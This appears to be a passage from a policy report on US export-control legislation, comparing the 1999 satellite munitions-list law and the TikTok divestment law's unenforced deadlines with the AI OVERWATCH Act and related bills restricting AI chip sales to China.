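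Congress moved satellites back to State Department control in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1999. Section 1513, printed in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522*, transferred all satellites and "related items" on Commerce's list to the State Department's Munitions List on March 15, 1999. Related items included fuel, test equipment and replacement parts. The section had no performance threshold, expiry date or waiver. Congress also required the Defense Department to monitor launches outside NATO and certain other allied countries at the exporter's expense, and required Americans to get a State Department license before helping to investigate a failed launch.

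Supporters said the law would stop China from stealing technology. Critics saw it as an attempt to discredit Clinton's policy of engagement with China, according to *Communications Satellites Made Legal for Export*. In *Statement on Signing the Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act*, Clinton (1998) said he was "strongly opposed" to the transfer and urged Congress to cancel it before it took effect. He signed the bill anyway, because the provision was a small part of it and the bill authorized the year's military spending. He could only tell agencies to process satellite applications about as quickly as Commerce had, as far as the law allowed.

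### What the law cost American manufacturers

Most estimates agree that American companies lost a large share of the satellite market, but the figures are poor. The White House's *Release of National Security Report on Revising U.S. Export Controls on Satellites* cited an industry assessment that the United States had 73% of world satellite exports in 1995 and by 2005 the number "had fallen a staggering 25 percent". That could mean a fall to 25%, a fall of 25 percentage points to 48%, or a fall of a quarter to about 55%. New Space Economy, crediting The Economist, reports a decline from 83% to about 50% by 2008.

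Estimates of lost revenue also vary. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents manufacturers, estimated losses of $21 billion from 1999 to 2009 and about 9,000 direct jobs a year, according to SpaceMart's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). New Space Economy cites an academic estimate of up to $6 billion between 1999 and the mid-2000s. Because the two cover different periods, their annual figures are closer than their totals, at about $2 billion for the association and about $1 billion for the academic estimate.

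It is harder to determine how much of the decline the law caused. The White House's comparison begins four years before the transfer took effect. Foreign manufacturers were also improving, and CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* notes that some European suppliers received subsidies. American companies would probably have lost some of their lead under any rules. The association and its members wanted the law repealed, so they had a reason to choose a high estimate.

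The evidence is better for how the law drove customers away. Under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), a European company that put one American part in its satellite needed American permission to reexport the whole satellite. The Commerce Department's rules normally required no such permission if controlled American content was under 25% of the satellite's value. A manufacturer could therefore avoid much uncertainty by replacing a cheap American part. *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), by the Departments of Defense and State, found that this uncertainty had encouraged other countries to develop "ITAR-free" satellites with no American suppliers. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space sold several of these for launch on Chinese rockets.

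This would hurt parts makers most, and a Center for Strategic and International Studies survey of more than 200 American companies found that it did. Smaller suppliers were hit especially hard because they relied on exports to help pay for research, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AIA backs study that claims export controls have hurt the satellite business*. The law very likely caused much of their loss, but the evidence is weaker for companies that built whole satellites, which also faced stronger foreign competitors.

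### Why the law lasted 14 years

By 2012 the departments responsible for national security wanted the law changed. They reported that keeping commonly available satellites on the Munitions List provided "no noticeable benefit to national security". Satellites and their parts were the only products with civilian uses that the law required the government to treat as weapons. The President could decide which list any other such product belonged on.

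Much of the licensing work had little effect. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 license applications for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7% without conditions and denied or returned 0.3%, about six applications. Those figures don't include buyers who had stopped ordering American parts.

The monitoring rules were also poorly targeted. For launches in Russia, the manufacturer had to guard the specially made table for holding the satellite, and American officials had to monitor it, even after the satellite was on the rocket. But the law did not require anyone to monitor American and Russian engineers discussing how to modify a Russian engine for an American rocket. The Defense Department could monitor such talks, but only at its own expense. An agency could have corrected a mismatch like this if the rules had been in its own regulations instead of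 a statute.

The administration stood to gain from this assessment, since it was asking Congress for more power. But Congress had commissioned the report, and it largely accepted the advice in the defense act for fiscal 2013. President Obama signed the act on January 2, 2013, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Law Clears Way for Satellites to be Removed from U.S. Munitions List*. The act repealed section 1513 but required the President to certify that moving any item off the Munitions List was in the interest of national security, as LexBlog explains. The State and Commerce Departments proposed rules to carry out the change that May, and most of the changes took effect in 2014. Manufacturers thus waited about five years for relief after Congress began to reconsider the restriction by requesting the study in 2009.

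The 2013 act kept an effective ban on exports of satellites and their parts to China, North Korea and countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism, according to SpaceNews. The Defense and State Departments had recommended refusing licenses for China, even for a European satellite containing a single American connector designed for satellites. They still considered the controls on China useful. The law was no longer useful for sales to allies, but Congress took 14 years to treat those sales differently from sales to China.

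### The TikTok law

President Trump first tried to ban TikTok by executive order in August 2020, using the emergency powers law IEEPA. Federal judges found that the order's prohibitions exceeded his authority and blocked them before they took effect. The Biden administration then spent two years negotiating security measures with ByteDance without reaching an agreement.

Congress settled the question of authority in April 2024 with the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. From January 19, 2025, American companies could not distribute, maintain or update TikTok unless ByteDance had given up control of its American operations. A company that broke the law faced a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per American user. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the maximum penalty for an app store was about $850 billion.

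A sale counted as a "qualified divestiture" only if the President determined that it would leave no foreign adversary in control of the app and would rule out any "operational relationship" between the American business and its former Chinese affiliates, including cooperation on running the recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data. He could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that there was progress toward such a sale.

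On January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the statute in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), although an earlier ban by executive order had failed in court. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but found that keeping China from collecting data on 170 million Americans was a good reason for the law and unrelated to speech.

### A year without enforcement

President Biden, who had signed the law, said he would not enforce the January 19 deadline because he was leaving office the next day, according to Fitzhenry's *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment* (2025). TikTok briefly shut down in the United States and then returned. President Trump, who now wanted to save the app, issued five orders delaying enforcement. Fox Business' *Trump, Bondi sued over TikTok deal that allegedly 'subverted' congressional authority* (2026) lists the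 length of each delay.

| Order signed | Length | End of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 75 days | April 5, 2025 |
| April 4, 2025 | 75 days | June 19, 2025 |
| June 19, 2025 | 90 days | September 17, 2025 |
| September 16, 2025 | 90 days | December 16, 2025 |
| September 25, 2025 | 120 days | January 23, 2026 |

The TikTok ban should have begun by April 19, 2025, even with the one extension that Congress allowed. In his first order, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law and did not use that extension.

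Apple and Google did not consider the order sufficient protection and kept TikTok out of their app stores until mid-February, when Attorney General Pam Bondi gave them assurances. She explained the legal basis for the delays in letters of April 5, collected in the Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025). Bondi wrote that the Constitution makes the President responsible for national security and foreign policy, and that Trump had found that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with those duties. She concluded that the law was "properly read not to infringe upon" such powers, so the companies had not violated it.

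The Justice Department went further in its letters to Apple and Google than in those to Amazon and Microsoft. It told Apple and Google that it was "irrevocably" giving up any claims for conduct during the delays, relying on the Attorney General's power to settle cases.

*The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (Rozenshtein, 2025) rejects this reasoning. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and courts have let a president's foreign affairs powers override a statute only in rare cases. The main modern example, *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), concerned the power to recognize foreign governments and their borders. A court may also read a statute narrowly to avoid a constitutional problem, but only if the text is ambiguous, and here Congress had stated exactly how much delay it would allow.

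Rozenshtein is persuasive on both points. Presidents have wide discretion over which cases to bring, and the government could have defended a short delay on that basis while a sale was close. But declining to sue a company does not make its conduct lawful. Rozenshtein also thinks the promises to Apple and Google probably would not bind a later administration. As with the AI Diffusion Rule, the five-year limit on seeking civil penalties means the government could in theory still sue over conduct from 2025 after Trump's term ends in January 2029.

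### Why nobody stopped the delays

Congress gave only the Attorney General the power to enforce the TikTok law, and Bondi told the companies that she would intervene in litigation to protect that exclusive power. The companies the law restricted wanted to keep TikTok available. Courts rarely order the government to prosecute or sue, and in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Congress could have held up funding or other legislation until Trump enforced the law, but it did not.

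Meta might have had standing to sue because it competes with TikTok for users and advertising, but it did not sue. Two shareholders in TikTok's competitors, Zhaocheng Anthony Tan and Garrett Reid, sued in the D.C. Circuit on March 5, 2026, after the delays had ended. They asked the court to declare the extensions and the eventual deal unlawful and to order the Attorney General to investigate violations. A former TikTok employee joined them under a pseudonym, saying that he had lost his job because of the deal and that it had reduced the value of his stock, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*.

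The government replied that shareholders cannot sue over harm to a company whose stock they own. It also argued that the plaintiffs had filed too late, because the law allows 90 days for a challenge and the last action a court could review was Trump's order of September 25, 2025. By that count, the deadline was December 24, about a month before the deal closed. The plaintiffs say the 90 days began on January 22, 2026, when Trump announced his approval of the completed deal. In July 2026 the court left the government's motion to dismiss to the judges who will hear the full case, and the case was still pending in November.

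### How the matter ended

In January 2026, TikTok's American operations passed to a joint venture in which ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's 20% limit. But ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the venture, which retrains it on American data, according to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* (2026). The investors suing the Trump administration also allege that the businesses still share software and staff, and that ByteDance receives aggregated data about American users.

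A license is hard to reconcile with a ban on "any cooperation with respect to the operation" of the algorithm. The government could answer that the American company now operates its own copy and that Congress left the determination to the President, but that answer is weak if the plaintiffs are right about the shared software and staff.

Under the law, ByteDance still gave up majority ownership, which neither the 2020 orders nor the Biden administration's negotiations had achieved. The threat of a ban probably helped, even though Trump kept postponing it. But he decided when the deadline would apply and whether the sale was sufficient, and more than nine months after the deal closed, no court had ruled on either decision. A statute that binds private companies can still go unenforced if only the executive can act on it.

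### What is different about chips

Presidents disliked the satellite law too, but they could not suspend it by doing nothing. Satellite makers needed a license to export, so government inaction blocked sales, whereas inaction kept TikTok available because the app needed no license. Chip controls resemble the satellite law in this respect. A president who wanted to allow chip sales to China would have to approve licenses, as Trump did for the H200, and Congress could prohibit those approvals.

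Chip performance also changes much faster than the satellite market did. Nvidia's B300 has nearly eleven times the TPP of the A100, which came out about five years earlier. Congress could list all satellites without setting a performance threshold, but a law on advanced chips has to separate them from ordinary ones. A law that fixed today's threshold of 4,800 TPP could eventually cover chips in ordinary office computers.

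The United States also restricted exports of fast computers in the 1990s. CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures* describes a 1999 Apple advertisement in which tanks surrounded a new Mac, a desktop computer whose performance exceeded the government's limit. Clinton could raise the limit, but the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998 required him to report the change to Congress and wait 180 days before it could take effect.

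A fixed definition can also become too narrow. BIS needed a year to control the A800, which Nvidia had designed to avoid the first chip rule. If the rule's limits had been fixed by statute, Congress would have had to pass another law to control the A800. If Congress had moved as slowly as it did on satellite reform, Nvidia could have released several generations of chips before the law changed.

Delays in enforcement would be harder to undo for chips than for TikTok. After a year of inaction, the government could still order app stores to remove TikTok, which would stop new downloads and updates, but it could not recover chips that had reached China during a similar delay.

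## The AI OVERWATCH Act and the 2027 defense bill

Congress has twice tried to limit AI chip sales to China through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. House and Senate negotiators dropped the first attempt, the GAIN AI Act, in December 2025. A year later, congressional leaders agreed to include the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, and the AI OVERWATCH Act in the 2027 bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before licensing weaker ones.

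### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed the GAIN AI Act. The act would have required makers of advanced chips to fill outstanding American orders before selling abroad and barred them from offering foreign buyers a better price, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its version of the 2026 NDAA, in a package of amendments it considered uncontroversial.

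Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the act, with White House support. Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025) reports that negotiators left the act out of the final bill, published on December 7. At the Senate hearing a year later, Jensen Huang testified that the best chips should go to American companies. According to Eastland, Banks then told him that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. Huang replied that he did not know its details.

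The GAIN AI Act would have put American buyers first only while chips were scarce, so this part of the act would not have stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China if it had made enough for everyone. BIS adopted part of the idea in its January 2026 rule, which makes exporters certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, though BIS can remove that condition at any time.

### Two classes of chips

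Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 18, 2025, the same month President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Its formal title begins *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (U.S. House, 2025). The committee approved it 42–2 in January 2026, with one member voting present. In April, Banks introduced a Senate version with Elizabeth Warren, two other Republicans and two other Democrats.

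Negotiators reached an agreement in early December 2026 without releasing the final text. The most recent full version is the amendment Mast offered to the House defense bill in June 2026. It would add a section to ECRA that divides data center chips into two classes.

| Class | Which chips | What BIS must do |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | Chips that meet the limits in 3A090, or have fast memory or fast links to other chips | Require a license and give Congress 30 days' notice before approving one |
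| Restricted | TPP of 21,000 or more | Refuse every license |
| | TPP of 1,600 or more and performance density of 21 or more | Refuse every license |
| | First marketed after January 1, 2026, and over the TPP and density limits in 3A090 | Refuse every license |

These rules would apply to sales to China, Hong Kong, Macau, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there, wherever they operate.

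The H200 would fall just outside the ban, with a TPP of 15,830 and a performance density of 19.4. Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of 36,000, would be well inside it. The H20 would be a covered chip despite its low TPP, because its memory is much faster than the limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second. BIS restricted the H20 in 2025 only by letter, but the act would put the license requirement for such chips in a statute.

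The clause on new chips is the strictest. A chip first marketed in 2027 with a TPP of 5,000 would be banned, although it has less than a third of the H200's processing power. Nvidia would therefore have much less reason to design chips just below the main limit, as it did with the A800 and H20. Most of China's legal supply would also stay at the level of 2025 designs, even as those became outdated.

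### How long the ban would last

Reports differ on the length of the ban. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reports that Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said it would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for at least two years. A news report reposted in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) said senators had shortened the ban from two years to 18 months. Eastland also gives 18 months as the minimum.

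Mast's text sets no end date for its ban on licenses for restricted chips. BIS can change the technical limits that define those chips, but not until 24 months after the Commerce Department sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a report on how to compete with China. BIS could then raise the TPP limit from 21,000 to 40,000, for example, and the B200 would fall below it. If the B200 also exceeded the density limit, BIS would have to change that limit too for the ban to stop covering the chip. The 18 months in later reports are probably a shorter version of this waiting period.

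To change the limits, BIS would have to conclude that the change does not harm national security, consult two congressional committees at least 30 days in advance and update the strategy. The Operating Committee for Export Policy, which is made up of executive branch officials, would also have to approve the change by majority vote. Congress would not vote, so after the waiting period a president with the departments' support could loosen the ban almost as easily as an ordinary BIS rule.

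The shorter waiting period could let BIS change the limits before Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029. If Commerce delivered the strategy in March 2027, BIS could change the limits in September 2028 under an 18-month wait, but not until March 2029, under the next president, if the wait were 24 months.

### What would happen to H200 sales

The act would cancel every existing license for covered chips, including what remains of the approvals for more than 879,000 H200s and similar chips. BIS would then have to refuse each new application within one business day, until 14 days after Commerce delivered the strategy. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so Commerce could prolong the halt by not finishing it, though an administration that wanted to resume sales would have reason to finish it quickly.

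The strategy must address the main dispute about the H200. Commerce has to determine whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own AI chips if it could buy American ones.

After the halt, BIS could license H200s again, but it would have to send the two committees each application and proposed license at least 30 days before approving the license. Congress learned most of the details of the 2026 sales only after BIS had approved them. Under the act, the committees would see the buyer, quantity and license conditions in advance.

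BIS would also have to certify several facts, including that the government has no information indicating that the buyer has supported, or will support, China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. BIS could hardly certify this honestly for Tencent, which is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips for American users, a requirement that preserves some of the GAIN AI Act.

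If officials took these certifications seriously, the certifications could block more sales than Congress would. But the new section would be part of ECRA, so the exemption from APA review would apply and a court would probably not examine whether a certification was true. The order to refuse licenses for restricted chips would be easier to enforce in court, because it is the kind of clear, mandatory command that the challengers in *Changji Esquel* could not find. A plaintiff would still need standing, and the chipmaker that received the unlawful license would not want to sue.

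### Why Congress can't simply veto a license

Mast's text bars BIS from issuing a license if Congress enacts a joint resolution against the license within 30 days. A joint resolution needs a majority in both chambers and then goes to the President, who can veto it. Since the President's administration would have proposed the license, a veto is likely.

Congress once had an easier method. It wrote "legislative vetoes" into many statutes, which let one or both chambers cancel an executive decision without the President's agreement. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned a foreign student who had overstayed his visa. Immigration officials had let him stay in the United States, but the House overruled them by its own vote. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the President.

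Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. The table assumes that every member votes and that Democrats vote together. It uses the majorities Democrats will have from January 2027, which are at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
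|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The President could therefore protect a license with the support of 34 of the 44 Republican senators. The 30-day limit would also help him. He has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a resolution, so his decision can take up 12 of the 30 days. That leaves 18 days for both chambers to pass the resolution and then override the veto. Congress could still pass a law canceling the license after the 30 days, but the chips might already have shipped.

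For notices sent between July 10 and September 7, when members of Congress are often away, Commerce must wait 60 days. But the clause on joint resolutions still gives Congress only 30 days, which looks like a drafting mistake.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), the version Banks introduced, has the same waiting period but no clause on joint resolutions. Congress can pass a joint resolution against a sale without such a clause, so the clause matters less than the notice, which members need in order to know about a sale and object to it.

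Congress would have much more power if it reversed the procedure and required a joint resolution to approve each license. This would be consistent with *Chadha*, because the sale would remain illegal unless both chambers and the President agreed to allow it. The act's ban on restricted chips similarly puts the burden on the President, at least until BIS can change the limits, but for the H200 the burden is on Congress.

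### The record on arms sales

Supporters compare the notice requirement to the procedure for selling weapons to foreign governments. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, said the bill would apply "the same oversight process used since 1976" for arms sales. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the President must notify Congress of large sales, usually 30 days in advance for countries that are not close allies.

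The comparison is less encouraging than supporters suggest. The 1976 law originally let Congress stop a sale by a resolution that did not go to the President. After *Chadha*, Congress amended the law in 1986 to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Congress appears never to have stopped an arms sale with one.

Congress came closest in 1986, when President Reagan wanted to sell missiles to Saudi Arabia. Both chambers passed a resolution against the sale with well over two-thirds of the vote, 356–62 in the House and 73–22 in the Senate. Reagan vetoed it, and several senators changed sides after he removed Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the deal. The Senate voted 66–34 to override, one vote short. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and no override attempt in the Senate got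 more than 46 votes.

Those resolutions also had a procedural advantage that Mast's text does not provide. If the committee does not act on an arms sale resolution, any senator can force the Senate to consider it, and opponents can't filibuster it. A resolution against a chip license would normally need 60 votes to end debate, and committee leaders could hold it past the deadline. Mast's text is stricter than the arms sales law in one respect, because it does not let the President skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency, as Trump did for arms sales in 2019.

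Congressional review can still influence a sale without stopping it. Reagan gave up the Stingers to save the rest of the deal, and administrations often negotiate with committee leaders before notifying Congress of an arms sale. A chip license for Tencent might attract similar pressure. But a large arms sale usually goes to one government, while BIS received dozens of applications for chip sales to China within a few months, so Congress would have trouble giving each one much attention.

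### The exemption for trusted companies and the remote access terms

Mast's text would loosen the rules for some American companies. BIS could designate an American cloud provider, such as Microsoft, as a "trusted United States person". The provider could then send advanced chips, including Blackwells, to its own data centers in countries such as Malaysia without the usual license.

To qualify, a company would have to keep at least half of its total computing power in the United States, verify its customers and meet security standards. Owners based in China and the other listed countries could hold no more than 10% of the company in total. It would also need yearly audits or signed statements of compliance. The domestic computing requirement resembles one in the AI Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule already exempts American-owned data centers from its new license requirement for five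 countries. The act would put a broader exemption into law, so a later administration could not end it by rule, although BIS would write the detailed standards.

The text exempts trusted companies from two sections of the EAR, but not from section 744.24, which covers remote access. Under the June wording, Microsoft would still need a license to supply more than 12 million TPP to ByteDance from Malaysia.

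The version in the defense bill also has provisions to prevent Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers, according to Eastland. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, supported that language, which is not in Mast's June text. If the language authorizes controls on remote access without requiring them, as the Remote Access Security Act does, a later administration could still repeal the November rule.

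### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would restrict the machines that China needs to make its own AI chips. It directs the Commerce and State Departments to persuade allies to adopt export controls like America's. If allies don't, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The main targets are ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for printing circuits onto silicon, and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The Dutch government objected. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. An earlier version would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines already in China. Negotiators softened this to a license requirement, so BIS could still approve the work. The act complements the ban on American chips, which has less effect if China can make enough of its own.

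### The arguments over the AI OVERWATCH Act

Supporters see advanced chips as military equipment. Mast told the committee that Nvidia could sell as many chips as it liked if they were only for video games, but that the bill concerned "the future of military warfare". FDD Action added that American companies should not have to wait behind Chinese ones for chips. Warren argued in September 2026 that Congress should set the policy by law instead of leaving it to negotiations between Trump and China.

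David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill in January, endorsing a social media post that said it would make it harder for Trump to position the United States favorably against China. The post also blamed Trump's political opponents for the bill, although Mast and 15 other Republicans were sponsoring it. Banks said in his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the act would reinforce Trump's own policy.

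Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the ban matches his stated policy. But the act would stop him from changing that policy for a trade deal, as he did with the Affiliates Rule, or from offering even a fairly weak new chip if it exceeded the 3A090 limits. Sacks values that flexibility, while supporters of the act such as Warren want to remove it. The more immediate conflict is over the H200, because the act would cancel existing licenses that Trump wanted BIS to grant.

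Darrell Issa, the California Republican who voted present, objected that Congress "is not a good regulator". He worried that a review at the end of the licensing process would delay chip production, and suggested moving it to the beginning. Manufacturers would then know sooner whether Congress objected. But BIS would not yet have written the license conditions or made its certifications, so Congress would have much less to review.

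Nvidia mainly argues that keeping it out of China gives Huawei a protected market. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the restrictions. But Beijing's own limits on H200 imports already give Huawei some protection, whatever Congress does. Blackwell sales might test that policy, since Chinese companies would want those chips more than H200s.

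Most large AI companies and their suppliers, with the notable exception of Anthropic, lobbied against the chip bills through industry groups. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to keep the defense bill from harming the AI chip industry.

### Where the defense bill stands

In July 2026, senators included all three chip measures in a manager's amendment (a package of changes that committee leaders assemble) to the 2027 defense bill. But on July 14 a Senate vote to begin debate on the bill failed 50–46 because it needed 60 votes. Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to the war with Iran. On July 22 the House passed its own version 219–206, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House version had no comparable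 chip restrictions.

The Nvidia scandal and the November election improved the bills' prospects. House Speaker Mike Johnson saw growing agreement on new restrictions, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune called them very likely. Republicans also had reason to act before they lost control of both chambers in January.

On December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve including the three measures in the final bill. Both chambers still had to pass it, and Trump had to sign it or let it become law. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so inclusion gave the chip measures a much better chance of becoming law than they would have had as separate bills.

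Attaching the measures to the defense bill also makes them harder to veto. In 1998 President Clinton signed a defense bill despite opposing its satellite provision. Trump vetoed the 2021 defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later by 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate. If Congress does not finish the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the new Congress will have to reintroduce the measures.
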